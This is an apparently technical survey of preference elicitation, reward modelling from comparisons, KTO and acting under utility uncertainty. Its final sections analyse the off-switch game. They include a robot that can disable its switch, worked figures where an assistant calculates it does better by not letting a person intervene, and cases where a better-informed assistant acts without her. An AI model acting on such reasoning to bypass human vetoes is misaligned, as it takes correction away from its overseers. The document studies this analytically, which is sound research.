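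In the money example, the sure $45,000 has a maximum regret of 0.15, when the exponent is 1.0, and the gamble has a maximum regret of 0.19, when the exponent is 0.3. The program would therefore recommend the sure sum and guarantee that it is within 0.15 of the best choice. Adding an exponent of 1.5 to the set raises the sure sum's maximum regret to 0.30 and switches the recommendation to the gamble. A Bayesian assistant that gave this exponent a probability of 1% would still take the sure sum. Minimax regret doesn't require a prior, but its recommendation depends much more on which utility functions are included.

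Wang and Boutilier compared rules for choosing questions, using simulated bidders with random utilities for three goods sold in separate auctions. One rule chose the question whose least helpful answer would most reduce the guaranteed upper bound on regret. It stopped making progress after at most five questions, when the true regret still averaged 0.3, because every remaining question had an answer that would leave the bound unchanged. A better rule weighted each possible answer by its probability, and it brought the average bound below 0.1 within 20 questions. The true regret was below 0.1 after five questions and almost zero by the twentieth, so the bound greatly overstated the regret.

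This second rule needs a probability distribution only to choose the questions. If the distribution is wrong, the interview may take longer, but the guarantee is still valid. A Bayesian expected loss doesn't have this guarantee, because the prior affects both the questions and the estimate of how good the recommendation is.

Both the guarantees and the true regrets depend on error-free answers, however, and Wang and Boutilier leave noisy ones to future work. Suppose our person's exponent is 0.5, but she carelessly takes the coin toss over a sure $30,000. A program that treats her answer as correct keeps only 1.0 of the three exponents. It recommends the 60% gamble with a guaranteed regret of zero, although her true regret is 0.07. An assistant using the logistic model would also switch to the gamble, but it would calculate an expected loss of 0.036. If it stops only when that loss is below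 0.02, it would ask another question and might discover the mistake.

### Questions that separate theories

So far, the program has used questions only to improve a particular decision. Psychologists more often want to learn about the person in general, or to find out which theory describes her choices. They can use *adaptive design optimisation*, which chooses the question x with the highest expected information gain,

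U(x) = Σ P(y | x) × D(y, x),

where the sum is over the possible answers y, and D(y, x) is the KL divergence between the distribution after that answer and the one before it. *Optimal Decision Stimuli for Risky Choice Experiments* applies this method to theories of risky choice, choosing new gambles for each trial of an experiment.

We can apply it to our person's certainty equivalent of $25,000 for the coin toss. A more curved utility function explains that value as well as a straighter one with probability weighting. Suppose the two explanations are equally likely and she makes a mistake one time in ten. More questions about the toss would give no information about which is right. We could instead offer her a choice between a 25% chance of $100,000 and a sure $10,000, which lies between the certainty equivalents the two explanations predict for that gamble. Her answer would give about 0.53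 bits and change the probabilities from 50:50 to 90:10.

A program can choose this question only if its model allows for probability weighting. Otherwise it may keep asking about 50-50 gambles and end with the narrow, misplaced posterior described earlier.

The prior also matters. In *Knowing what to know*, Sloman, Cavagnaro and Broomell (2024) simulated experiments whose priors did not match the participants. Adaptive design still estimated a parameter of a known model better than other ways of choosing questions did. But when the aim was to choose between models, a mismatched prior could favour the wrong one, and adaptive design made this worse. A model's predictions are averages over its prior on the parameters, so a true theory can predict badly if that prior is wrong. If our person's probability weighting is slight but the questioner's prior assumes that anyone who weights probabilities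 does so heavily, expected utility theory may appear to fit her better.

In robotics, too, the best questions for learning a whole reward function differ from those for finding the best option. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023) ask people to compare two robot movements, such as two shots in a version of mini-golf. They model the person's reward function with a Gaussian process and choose the comparisons that give the most information about it. They also developed a variant that searches only for the best movement. With very little data, the variant came closest to finding it, while the original method did better only after many comparisons, if at all. An assistant that has to make one decision should usually ask questions aimed at finding the best option, though it may need to start again for the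 next decision.

### Outcomes with many attributes

Choosing good questions isn't enough when there are too many outcomes. If a product has ten attributes with four possible values each, it comes in 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions. An *additive* utility function makes this manageable by giving each attribute its own function:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + …

Each vᵢ runs from 0 for the attribute's worst value to 1 for its best, and the weight λᵢ measures how much the attribute matters. The questioner then needs only about 30 numbers instead of a million. This requires the strong assumption that the person cares only about how likely each attribute's values are, not about how they combine. For example, someone hiring a car would have to be indifferent between two even-chance gambles. The first gives either a large car with a large boot or a small car with a small boot. The second gives either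 a large car with a small boot or a small car with a large boot. A family with a lot of luggage might well prefer one of these gambles to the other.

*Generalised additive* utility functions allow for such combinations by adding up functions of small groups of attributes, which may overlap. With three attributes, for example,

u(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁, x₂) + u₂(x₂, x₃).

Because the groups overlap in x₂, we can add any function of x₂ to u₁ and subtract it from u₂ without changing the total, so the values of u₁ alone don't show which combinations the person prefers. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, solve this by holding neighbouring attributes at standard values. To learn about u₁, the questioner fixes x₃ and uses standard gambles over x₁ and x₂. Attributes that share no group with these two can take any value, so the question need not mention them.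 These *local questions* are much easier than comparing complete cars, although the questioner still needs up to two questions about complete outcomes per group to put the groups on a common scale.

Braziunas and Boutilier tested this on a car-hire problem with 26 attributes and almost 62 billion combinations. They divided the attributes into 13 groups, which reduced the problem to 378 utility parameters. Their program could find the local question with the highest myopic value in about a second. With simulated customers, 50 questions chosen this way cut the error in the recommendation by at least half. Choosing the outcomes at random reduced the error by at most 20%, even after 100 questions.

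These percentages overstate the benefit when the prior is already good. With a uniform prior, the initial error was about 13% of the best achievable utility, so halving it was a substantial gain. With an informative prior, it was only slightly over 2%, so 50 questions gained the customer little more than a percentage point. On average, the myopic value fell to zero after 20 to 30 questions, and the program then chose questions at random. The simulation also favored the method, because the customers made no mistakes and the program already knew the grouping and the utilities of the complete outcomes that fix the common scale. With 13 groups, learning those utilities could mean asking a real customer 26 of the hardest questions.

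### Using causes to find the structure

Someone still has to decide which attributes belong together. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes deriving the grouping from a graph of causes and effects. For example, the value of taking a headache pill depends on whether you have a headache, because you believe the pill relieves headaches. If you learned that it had no effect, the dependence should disappear.

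Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is already settled:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y).

Under the proposed condition, once a variable's immediate effects are fixed, its added value does not depend on anything else in the graph except possibly its causes. The utility of a complete outcome is then the sum of every variable's value given its immediate effects.

The questioner can therefore work backwards from the final effects. In Vassend's example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms or cause an adverse reaction, which affect the length of the hospital stay and the patient's welfare. The questioner first asks about welfare, then about length of stay given welfare, then about symptoms and adverse reactions given both, and finally about the antibiotic given symptoms and adverse reactions. The last question can leave out the patient's risk factor for adverse reactions, because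 it already specifies whether a reaction occurs. For 20 yes-or-no variables with at most three immediate effects each, Vassend's rough upper bound is 320 values to elicit, instead of about a million for all the combinations.

The graph also helps when knowledge changes. If doctors discover a new side effect that two drugs cause together, the questioner has to ask about that side effect and revise the values of its direct causes, but can keep all the other values. The graph must include every effect that two variables share, because leaving one out would make the variables look independent when they are not.

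Vassend's case for the method is theoretical. The condition describes what a person's utilities should be like given her causal beliefs, and her actual utilities may differ. A parent may care that two children receive equal gifts, which makes the value of one gift depend on the other even if neither gift affects anything else they share. Vassend accepts that many dependencies between utilities fall outside the condition. A questioner who relies on it will never ask the questions that would reveal them, so a few questions about complete outcomes would be a sensible check.

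### Free text and predicted answers

All these methods require a list, in advance, of the outcomes or the attributes that describe them. The prenatal model has 108 outcomes, the car-hire problem has 26 attributes, and Bıyık and colleagues describe a robot's movements by a small number of features. No such list exists for a language model's replies. Accuracy, tone and length all matter, but their values don't simply add up, since a pleasant tone may be worthless or even harmful in dangerous medical advice. The program also can't search all possible replies for the best one, as the first step of the procedure requires. It could compare a few dozen sampled replies, but the value of a question would then depend on which replies were sampled.

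A language model might help by turning an abstract comparison between attributes into a choice between two concrete replies, or by writing the replies for a standard gamble. None of the experiments above tested whether people can answer such questions consistently. Rewriting a question could also introduce bias, since Lenert and colleagues changed people's utilities just by changing the search procedure.

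A language model could also provide a prior, by predicting a person's answers when there is no database of earlier interviews. The danger is trusting the predictions too much. Suppose a model predicts that our person would take $30,000 over the coin toss, and such predictions are right 70% of the time. Starting from equal probabilities, an assistant using the correct accuracy should give the three exponents probabilities of 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18. The expected loss for the choice between $45,000 and the 60% gamble is then 0.026, so with a threshold of 0.02 the assistant would ask her a question. If it wrongly assumed that the predictions were right 95% of the time, it would calculate an expected loss of only 0.004 and decide for her without asking anything.

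More predictions from the same model would not solve this, because they would probably share its error about her attitude to risk, much as her 16 answers about even chances shared an error. A designer can limit the damage by using predicted answers only to choose questions, as Wang and Boutilier do with their probabilities, and deciding when to stop based on the person's own answers.

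## What a reward model fitted to comparisons learns instead

Developers of language models train a neural network to score text, so they don't need a list of outcomes. The network can score any reply, including a new one, and it learns from comparisons that annotators can make without thinking about probabilities. But these comparisons provide far more information about which replies are better than about how much better they are.

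### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard procedure, as Liu and colleagues describe it, starts with a language model already trained on example answers. Annotators then compare pairs of replies to the same prompt. In one comparison from the PRISM dataset, the prompt was a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model's reply was "Jacob Zuma". The annotator preferred another model's reply, which gave Cyril Ramaphosa's name and included advice to check a recent source.

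The developers use these choices to fit a score r(x, y) for each prompt x and reply y. If y₁ is the reply the annotator preferred and y₂ is the other one, the Bradley–Terry model gives that choice the probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Making the recorded choices as probable as possible means minimising the loss

L = −average of log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

over all the comparisons. Suppose the untrained network scores the Ramaphosa reply 0.9 and the Zuma reply 0.4. The gap of 0.5 gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.62, and the loss for this pair is 0.47. Training changes the network's weights to widen the gap. The strength of the push is proportional to the probability the model gives to the opposite choice, here 0.38. At a gap of 4.6 it would be only 0.01, so training concentrates on pairs that the network still gets wrong or finds close.

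After training, the developers keep one set of weights, which gives no estimate of how far a score might be wrong. The network can still output probabilities such as 0.62, but these are estimates of how often annotators will choose one reply over another.

In the last stage, the developers train the language model to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the model in training, which produces the replies y, and π_ref is the reference version from before this stage. The weight β sets the strength of the KL penalty and is unrelated to the β we used earlier for the precision of a person's choices. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose β is 0.5 and two replies are equally likely under π_ref. If their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring reply becomes about 7.4 times as likely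 as the other. The model's behaviour therefore depends on the size of the gap between scores as well as their order.

### Where the gaps come from

Our person's choices between sure sums fit every rising utility curve, so the Bradley–Terry model has to estimate the distances between utilities from her mistakes. The more consistently she chooses one sum over another, the larger the estimated utility gap between them.

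*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) traces the use of the Bradley-Terry model for human feedback to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. The model is much older, and statisticians use it to estimate players' abilities from game results. A player's rating only has to predict how often she will win, but a utility also has to measure how much a win is worth, which the frequency of choices may not show.

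Suppose she chooses $30,000 over $20,000 in 99% of trials, and $100,000 over $90,000 equally often. The log-odds of a 99% choice are ln(0.99/0.01) ≈ 4.6, so the fitted model gives both pairs a utility gap of 4.6. But if her utility is (x/100)^0.5, with x in thousands of dollars, the true gaps are 0.10 and 0.05. To match the Bradley–Terry model, she would have to choose $100,000 over $90,000 only about 91% of the time, and hardly anyone would turn down an extra $10,000 9% of the time. Her rare mistakes come from misreading the question or pressing the wrong key, and their frequency has little to do with what the money is worth to her.

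Real datasets make the problem worse because, as Whitfill and Slocum point out, they typically contain only one comparison of each pair, which can't show how often people prefer one reply to the other. The loss for that pair keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows, from 0.01 at a gap of 4.6 to 0.00005 at a gap of 10, so the best-fitting gap for an isolated pair is infinite. The scores stay finite because the network has to score similar replies similarly, and because the developers stop training or penalise large scores. These constraints therefore help determine how much better one reply appears to be than another.

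When several annotators do judge the same pair, their disagreements also affect the reward gap. A 70:30 split gives a gap of 0.85, whether every annotator chooses the same reply 70% of the time or 70% of annotators firmly prefer it and 30% firmly prefer the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify the distribution of preferences among annotators who differ. Identifying it requires rankings of three or more replies.

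*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) describes a further ambiguity. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

attention × (difference in reward) + default,

where the default is a tendency that operates without regard to the reward, such as a habit of picking the longer reply. With no default, attention of 46 and a utility difference of 0.10 give log-odds of 4.6, and so do attention of 92 and a difference of 0.05. Our person's true utilities therefore fit her choices perfectly, but so do equal gaps with equal attention. The paper proves that, for any rewards at all, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly. A Bayesian prior, a larger network or more comparisons of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity.

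The level of the scores is arbitrary too. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) explains that what the data can identify depends on which items people have compared. Annotators usually compare replies to the same prompt, so a developer could add 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt without contradicting any of those comparisons. This shift is harmless in the KL objective because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, but errors in the gaps between the scores of replies to the same prompt do not cancel.

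### When the gaps matter

To pick the best of several finished replies, a system needs only their order. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* therefore proposes training objectives that aim to get the order right without assuming a particular formula for the choice probabilities. The sizes of the differences in utility also matter when an action can lead to more than one outcome.

Suppose our person has a 40% chance of ending up with $20,000 and a 60% chance of $90,000, and an assistant can add $10,000 to only one of these outcomes. With the fitted gaps, raising the lower outcome is worth 0.4 × 4.6 = 1.84 and raising the higher one is worth 0.6 × 4.6 = 2.76, so the assistant raises the higher one. In her true utilities, the improvements are worth 0.040 and 0.031, so it should have raised the lower one. The assistant treats her as indifferent to risk, although nobody asked her about risk. It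 would make this mistake whenever the chance of the lower outcome was between 34% and 50%.

The error can be much larger when one outcome is disastrous. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) considers a choice between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose that 99% of annotators prefer the good result to the mediocre one, and 99% prefer the mediocre result to the catastrophe. Both fitted reward gaps are again 4.6, so a system that maximises expected reward will take the risky action as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 50%. If the loss from mediocre to catastrophic is really 100 times the gain from mediocre to good, the system should refuse the risky action when the chance of catastrophe is above about 1%.

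A language model has a version of this problem even if its replies have no uncertain consequences, because it samples them at random. Whitfill and Slocum treat a language model as a function that assigns a lottery over replies to each prompt, so choosing between two models means choosing between two sets of lotteries. Training also makes a model better on some prompts and worse on others. In one run that Whitfill and Slocum tracked, the overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts they checked ended with a higher loss than they started with. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot show whether the improvements on other prompts outweighed these declines.

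### Comparing lotteries, and cheaper remedies

However, a developer could fit a reward model to pairwise comparisons of gambles instead of sure outcomes, because the Bradley–Terry model has the same form as the logistic response model we used for our person's choices.

Choices between gambles supply the missing distances between rewards. Our person is indifferent between $50,000 and a 71% chance of $100,000, so she should choose each about half the time. The log-odds are then zero, so r(50) lies 71% of the way from r(0) to r(100), however precise her choices are. With sure sums of money, she is indifferent only when the sums are equal, so every estimate of distance depends on the precision of her choices. But gambles bring back the problem of probability weighting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* stresses that random noise cannot account for such systematic errors.

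People can make these comparisons quickly, at least for money. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs and then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. The whole experiment took 27 minutes on average. An agent that received a person's 13 choices correctly predicted 74% of that person's choices in a new set of similar problems, compared with 71% for an agent that received the written instructions. As few as two choices were enough to match the instructions. The advantage is small, and the agent, Claude Opus 4.5, predicted the choices directly instead of fitting a utility function. People who made more Allais-type choices were harder to predict from either their choices or their instructions.

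For text, people can also compare whole distributions of behaviour by choosing between language models. Whitfill and Slocum prove that such preferences, if they satisfy the usual axioms, determine the reward up to a common scale and a separate constant for each prompt, which is enough for the KL objective. These preferences are hard to collect, however, because Whitfill and Slocum estimate that someone might need weeks to decide between two real models.

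They therefore tested a case small enough for people to judge, with two models that differed on only three prompts. Annotators chose between the models and said how much they would pay for the better reply to each prompt. Training on these amounts favoured the model that the annotator preferred, or liked equally, in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain comparisons. In a full training run on their 25,000 payment judgements, the win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, rose from 3.8% to 5.9%. These results suggest that it helps to know how strongly people prefer one reply to another, though the annotators never paid anything.

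Annotators told Whitfill and Slocum that naming an amount took only about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. Kaufmann and colleagues avoid this extra time by using data that developers may already have. Their method ranks comparisons by strength of preference, assuming that preferences are stronger when people answer faster or when annotators agree more. It can rank each annotator's answers separately, since some people answer faster than others. In simulations, it matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with only 61–83% as many comparisons. But response times, like choice frequencies, may not show how strong a preference is. Our person would probably choose $30,000 over $20,000 as quickly as $100,000 over $90,000, and an annotator may spot a spelling mistake faster than a dangerous dose.

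The best argument for plain comparisons is that they already work at scale. A reward model trained on pairs that annotators have judged can score replies they haven't judged, which no method that values outcomes one at a time can do. Asking people to choose between gambles over replies is still largely a proposal, and Whitfill and Slocum list such choices among the methods for future work to study. For ordinary chatbot replies, where most mistakes are minor, a score that is easy to obtain but unreliable about how much better one reply is than another may be more useful than an accurate utility function for a few dozen outcomes. The argument for comparisons is much weaker when a system takes actions that have a small chance of causing serious harm.

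### What KTO takes from prospect theory

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, present a training method based on prospect theory, so it might seem to build human risk attitudes into a language model. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It uses no pairs and no separate reward model. Annotators, or existing data, label single replies as desirable or undesirable, and training adjusts the language model to increase the value

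- λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀)) for a desirable reply,
- λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r)) for an undesirable one.

Here r is the logarithm of π/π_ref, so it measures how much more likely the reply has become since training began. The reference point z₀ is an estimate of the KL divergence between π and π_ref.

Three features come from prospect theory: the reference point, a curve that flattens on both sides of it, and separate weights for good and bad replies. Ethayarajh and colleagues leave out probability weighting because people never see the full distribution of a model's replies. They also replace the theory's power curve with a logistic one, which is more stable in training.

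KTO does not measure anyone's attitude to risk or loss; Ethayarajh and colleagues treat β, λ_D and λ_U as settings to tune for benchmark performance. By default, both λs are 1, which means no loss aversion, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's median student counted losses 2.25 times as much as gains. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved the weight on desirable replies, bringing the ratio of λ_U to λ_D close to that figure, the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. The best settings for training a model may therefore be far from the values that describe people. Since r is a log-probability, the bend in KTO's curve shows how a change in the model affects training, not how a person values a better reply.

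KTO works well as a training method, scoring 53.5% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model directly on pairs. This is evidence for the shape of the loss function, regardless of whether that shape came from psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues also prove that two reward functions can predict the same Bradley–Terry choices and lead to the same optimal language model, yet imply different prospect-theory values, so developers can't recover those values from comparisons alone.

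### Utilities fitted to language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, did use lotteries to check utilities fitted to comparisons. Their subjects were language models, not people. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They put each pair in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with its own mean μ and variance s²:

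P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As in the Bradley–Terry model, the distances come from the noise in the choices. The variances describe that noise, and are not a posterior on the means.

Mazeika and colleagues then added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and fitted a utility to each lottery from the model's choices. If the model follows expected utility theory and the distances between fitted utilities are right, a lottery's utility should equal the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. The typical gap between the two was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to judge the probabilities itself, such as how likely a party was to win an election.

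This is the right test for reward models because it compares distances inferred from noise with distances implied by gambles. But a good result for language models can't show that the two sets of distances would match for people, whose choices between gambles deviate from expected utility theory in the ways Allais described. Testing that would require the same experiment with human annotators.

Later work also casts doubt on how coherent the models' own preferences are. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 of the original outcomes, wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, and compared all seven versions with 30 other statements. A model that prefers an outcome to some alternative should also prefer an improved version of that outcome, so it should never choose the outcome less often as the versions get stronger. For GPT-5.4, this held in only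 41% of cases without reasoning and 59% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict, since one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results don't support the claim that coherence simply increases with scale.

The models in most such studies also face no consequences from their choices. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) instead made 20 models perform the tasks they chose, because a model's stated preferences may not match its behavior.

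### The two approaches compared

The table compares the standard reward model with a posterior over utilities learned from choices between gambles. A developer can combine features of both, for example by fitting a Bayesian reward model or an ensemble.

| | Gambles with a posterior | Standard reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Data** | Choices between lotteries with stated probabilities, usually from the person the system will serve | Choices between two replies to the same prompt, usually one choice per pair, from many annotators |
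| **Cost** | More effort per answer, but a good prior can reduce an interview to a few questions | Less effort per answer, but training needs many thousands of answers |
| **Scale** | Outcomes that someone can list or describe by their attributes; largely untried for text | Any text, including replies that nobody has compared |
| **Risk attitude** | Measured, provided the response model allows for probability weighting and loss aversion | Not measured; distances depend on choice noise and training settings |
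| **Stated uncertainty** | A distribution over utility functions, reliable only if the prior and response model are adequate | None about the score; the output probabilities describe annotators' choices |

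## Acting on the posterior: when uncertainty changes the choice

To choose an action, an assistant that has kept a posterior usually calculates each option's expected utility on every candidate curve, then averages the results, weighting each curve by its posterior probability. *On the Foundations of Expected Expected Utility* (Boutilier, 2003) examines this average, called the option's *expected expected utility*. In a single decision with nothing more to learn, this rule does not use the posterior's spread.

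### Why the spread drops out

Suppose option d leads to outcome x with probability P(x | d), and candidate curve uₖ has posterior probability wₖ. Then

EEU(d) = Σₖ wₖ × Σₓ P(x | d) uₖ(x) = Σₓ P(x | d) × ū(x), where ū(x) = Σₖ wₖ uₖ(x).

The calculation consists only of sums and products, so we can average over the curves first. This gives ū(x), the posterior mean utility of x. Nothing else about the posterior remains in the formula, so a wide posterior and a narrow one with the same means lead to the same choice. According to *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), it is well known that an agent in a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence, can replace the distribution over reward functions with its average if it can't learn more about its reward.

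The derivation assumes that the outcome probabilities are the same whichever curve is hers. Houlding's *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility* (2008) gives a case where they aren't. A shop sells either carrot cake or sponge cake, and its owner is good at guessing which one the day's customers will like. Suppose a customer is equally likely to love carrot and hate sponge or the reverse, with utilities of 1 and 0. Each cake has a mean utility of 0.5. But if the owner guesses right 80% of the time, visiting the shop has an expected utility of 0.8, which we can't calculate from the two means alone. We can ignore this complication for sums of money with stated probabilities.

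The posterior mean can still lead to a different choice from a point estimate. After our person took a sure $30,000 over the coin toss, the exponents 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 had posterior probabilities of 0.54, 0.38 and 0.07. Suppose an assistant must now choose for her between $30,000 and a 65% chance of $100,000, which has an expected utility of 0.65 on every curve. On the most probable curve, u(30) is 0.70, so an assistant using that curve alone would choose the sure sum. The posterior mean of u(30) is 0.61, so an assistant using the mean would choose the gamble. The sure sum is better by only 0.05 on the most probable curve, while the gamble is better by 0.10 and 0.35 on the other two, and these larger differences outweigh the first even after weighting by probability.

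The assistant's choice can depend on whether it averages the exponents or the utilities. The mean exponent is 0.43, and the curve with that exponent puts u(30) at 0.597, slightly below the mean utility of 0.611. An assistant that used this curve would take a 60% chance of $100,000 over the $30,000, while one that averaged the utilities would take the $30,000. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) proves that the best a robot can do is act on the posterior mean of its reward parameters. But the reward in its model is a weighted sum of features, so averaging the parameters is equivalent to averaging the rewards, which isn't true for curved utilities.

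For a one-off decision, a single reward model would be as good as a full posterior if it happened to equal the posterior mean. Keeping the posterior helps because it supplies this mean and lets the assistant revise it correctly when another answer arrives.

### Putting the candidates on one scale

Averaging over candidate utility functions raises a problem that doesn't exist for a single function. Boutilier warns that decisions based on expected expected utility depend on how the designer represents each function. Multiplying one candidate by 10 doesn't change the preferences it describes, but it gives that candidate ten times the influence on the average.

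A person can choose between a sure $30,000 and an even chance of $100,000. So far we have set u(100) = 1 on every curve, which gives the sure sum an average utility of 0.61 and the gamble 0.50. If we instead use x^a directly, with x in thousands of dollars, the averages are as follows.

| Exponent | Probability | Sure $30,000 | Even chance of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
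| 0.5 | 0.38 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.07 | 30 | 50 |
| **Average** | | **5.8** | **6.7** |

The assistant now takes the gamble, although two curves with a combined probability of 93% favour the sure sum. The straight line has a probability of only 7%, but its utilities are large enough to outweigh those of the other two curves. Measuring money in units of $100,000 instead of $1,000 would restore the original choice, and under any sensible method the choice should not depend on the unit.

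Only the choice of unit causes this problem, because moving a curve's zero adds the same constant to the average of every option and leaves their ranking unchanged. *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (2013), which sorts people's utility functions into clusters, requires a shared zero and scale before comparing them.

According to Houlding, Boutilier solves this by assuming *extremum equivalence*, which means that every candidate has the same best and worst outcomes. The designer sets the utilities of these outcomes to 1 and 0. Our curves satisfy the assumption because $100,000 is the best outcome and $0 the worst on all of them. Houlding objects that the assumption is unreasonable for many decisions. Someone who has never eaten a banana may be unsure whether she prefers bananas or apples, and then the best outcome differs between candidates.

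Houlding instead proposes asking about gambles over pairs, each made up of an outcome and a set of preferences. In one example, a patient is unsure how much she will mind side effects. Treatments are scored from 0 to 1 for mildness of side effects (s) and speed of recovery (t). Under the first candidate set of preferences, she cares only about recovery, so her utility is t. Under the second, she cares equally about both, so her utility is a rescaled version of 0.5s + 0.5t. She judges the best possible result under the second set to be as good as a 70% chance of the best result under the first and a 30% chance of the worst. She judges the worst possible result under the second set to be as good as a 20% chance of the best result under the first and an 80% chance of the worst. Her utility under the second set must therefore range from 0.2 to 0.7, which makes it 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.5s + 0.5t).

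The choice of scale can change which treatment she gets. Suppose one treatment has s = 1 and t = 0.5, another has s = 0.3 and t = 0.7, and the two candidate utility functions are equally likely. If both functions are scaled from 0 to 1, the first treatment scores higher, at 0.625 against 0.600. On the scale from her answers, the second scores higher, at 0.575 against 0.538.

But her answers concern gambles that nobody could run, because she can't choose her preferences or draw lots for them. Houlding concedes that the task is difficult and may be impossible with many candidates. Setting u(100) = 1 avoids the question for our person by assuming that the difference between nothing and $100,000 matters equally to her whichever curve is hers. The answers she has given neither support nor contradict that assumption.

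### Asking first

The spread of the posterior matters when the assistant can learn something before it acts. A question, for example, is worth asking only if the best action differs between the candidate utilities. The spread also matters when a person can stop the assistant, because her decision to do so is evidence about her utilities.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study this with a simple game. A robot can disable or bypass its off switch and immediately take an action a, whose utility to the human is Uₐ. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can announce that it intends to do a and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off. The human knows Uₐ, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

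In our example, she holds a sure $30,000 and the assistant is considering swapping it for the 65% chance of $100,000. The swap changes her utility by −0.05, +0.10 or +0.35, depending on the curve, and by +0.040 on average. If the assistant proposes the swap and she never makes mistakes, she will veto it when it would hurt her and accept it otherwise, so the average gain rises to 0.065. The difference of 0.025 is the assistant's incentive to leave her the veto. It equals the probability that the swap would hurt her times the utility she would lose (0.54 × 0.05, with both factors rounded).

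Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. With a rational human, the incentive is

Δ = min{E[Uₐ | Uₐ > 0] × P(Uₐ > 0), E[−Uₐ | Uₐ < 0] × P(Uₐ < 0)},

which is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad. A robot that is certain gets no benefit from waiting. An assistant that kept only the curve with a = 0.5 would be sure that the swap was worth 0.10 and would see nothing to learn from her reaction.

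Her mistakes weaken the incentive. In the table, her vetoes follow the logistic response model, the posterior is fixed, and only how reliably she uses the veto changes.

| Her vetoes | Average gain from proposing the swap | Compared with acting at once |
|---|---|---|
| Never mistaken | 0.065 | +0.025 |
| Precision 10, as in her earlier answers | 0.044 | +0.005 |
| Precision 5, if she is distracted | 0.035 | −0.004 |

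In the last row, the assistant calculates that it does better for her if it doesn't let her intervene. The assistant with the single curve calculates the same even at precision 10, because it values the swap at 0.10 but proposing it at only 0.075. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot certain of her preferences should wait only if she is perfectly rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues confirm for several models of imperfect rationality that deference requires uncertainty, though the last row shows that uncertainty isn't enough.

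When the robot's belief about Uₐ is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive splits into two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(Uₐ)] − |μ| × P(correction).

Here π(Uₐ) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. The first part grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track her interests. The second is the robot's expected loss if the switch went off at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do, and the toddler can't judge its driving, so the car has good reason not to offer her an off switch.

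The robot's incentive to wait shrinks quickly as it learns. With a rational human and μ = 1, the incentive falls from 0.083 when σ is 1 to 0.004 when σ is 0.5. At that point even a small penalty for interrupting her would outweigh it. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, keeping the robot artificially unsure strengthened the incentive, but the robot was most useful when its stated uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Artificial doubt reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from, because it was then worse at picking which one to propose.

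In the game, the human's veto is also the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult them and then decide. The game also assumes that the human knows what the action will do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and lets the human and the assistant each see things the other does not. Even a perfectly rational person may then veto a good action because she lacks a fact, which gives a better-informed assistant a reason to go ahead without her.

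### When the model is wrong

This kind of deference depends on the assistant being uncertain about the right things. Milli and colleagues examine what happens when it isn't, using simulations where a human gives an order each round and the robot decides whether to follow it. If the robot's model is correct and the human is imperfect, a robot that infers her preferences and acts on the posterior mean always does at least as well as one that simply obeys. Under these conditions, it also obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.

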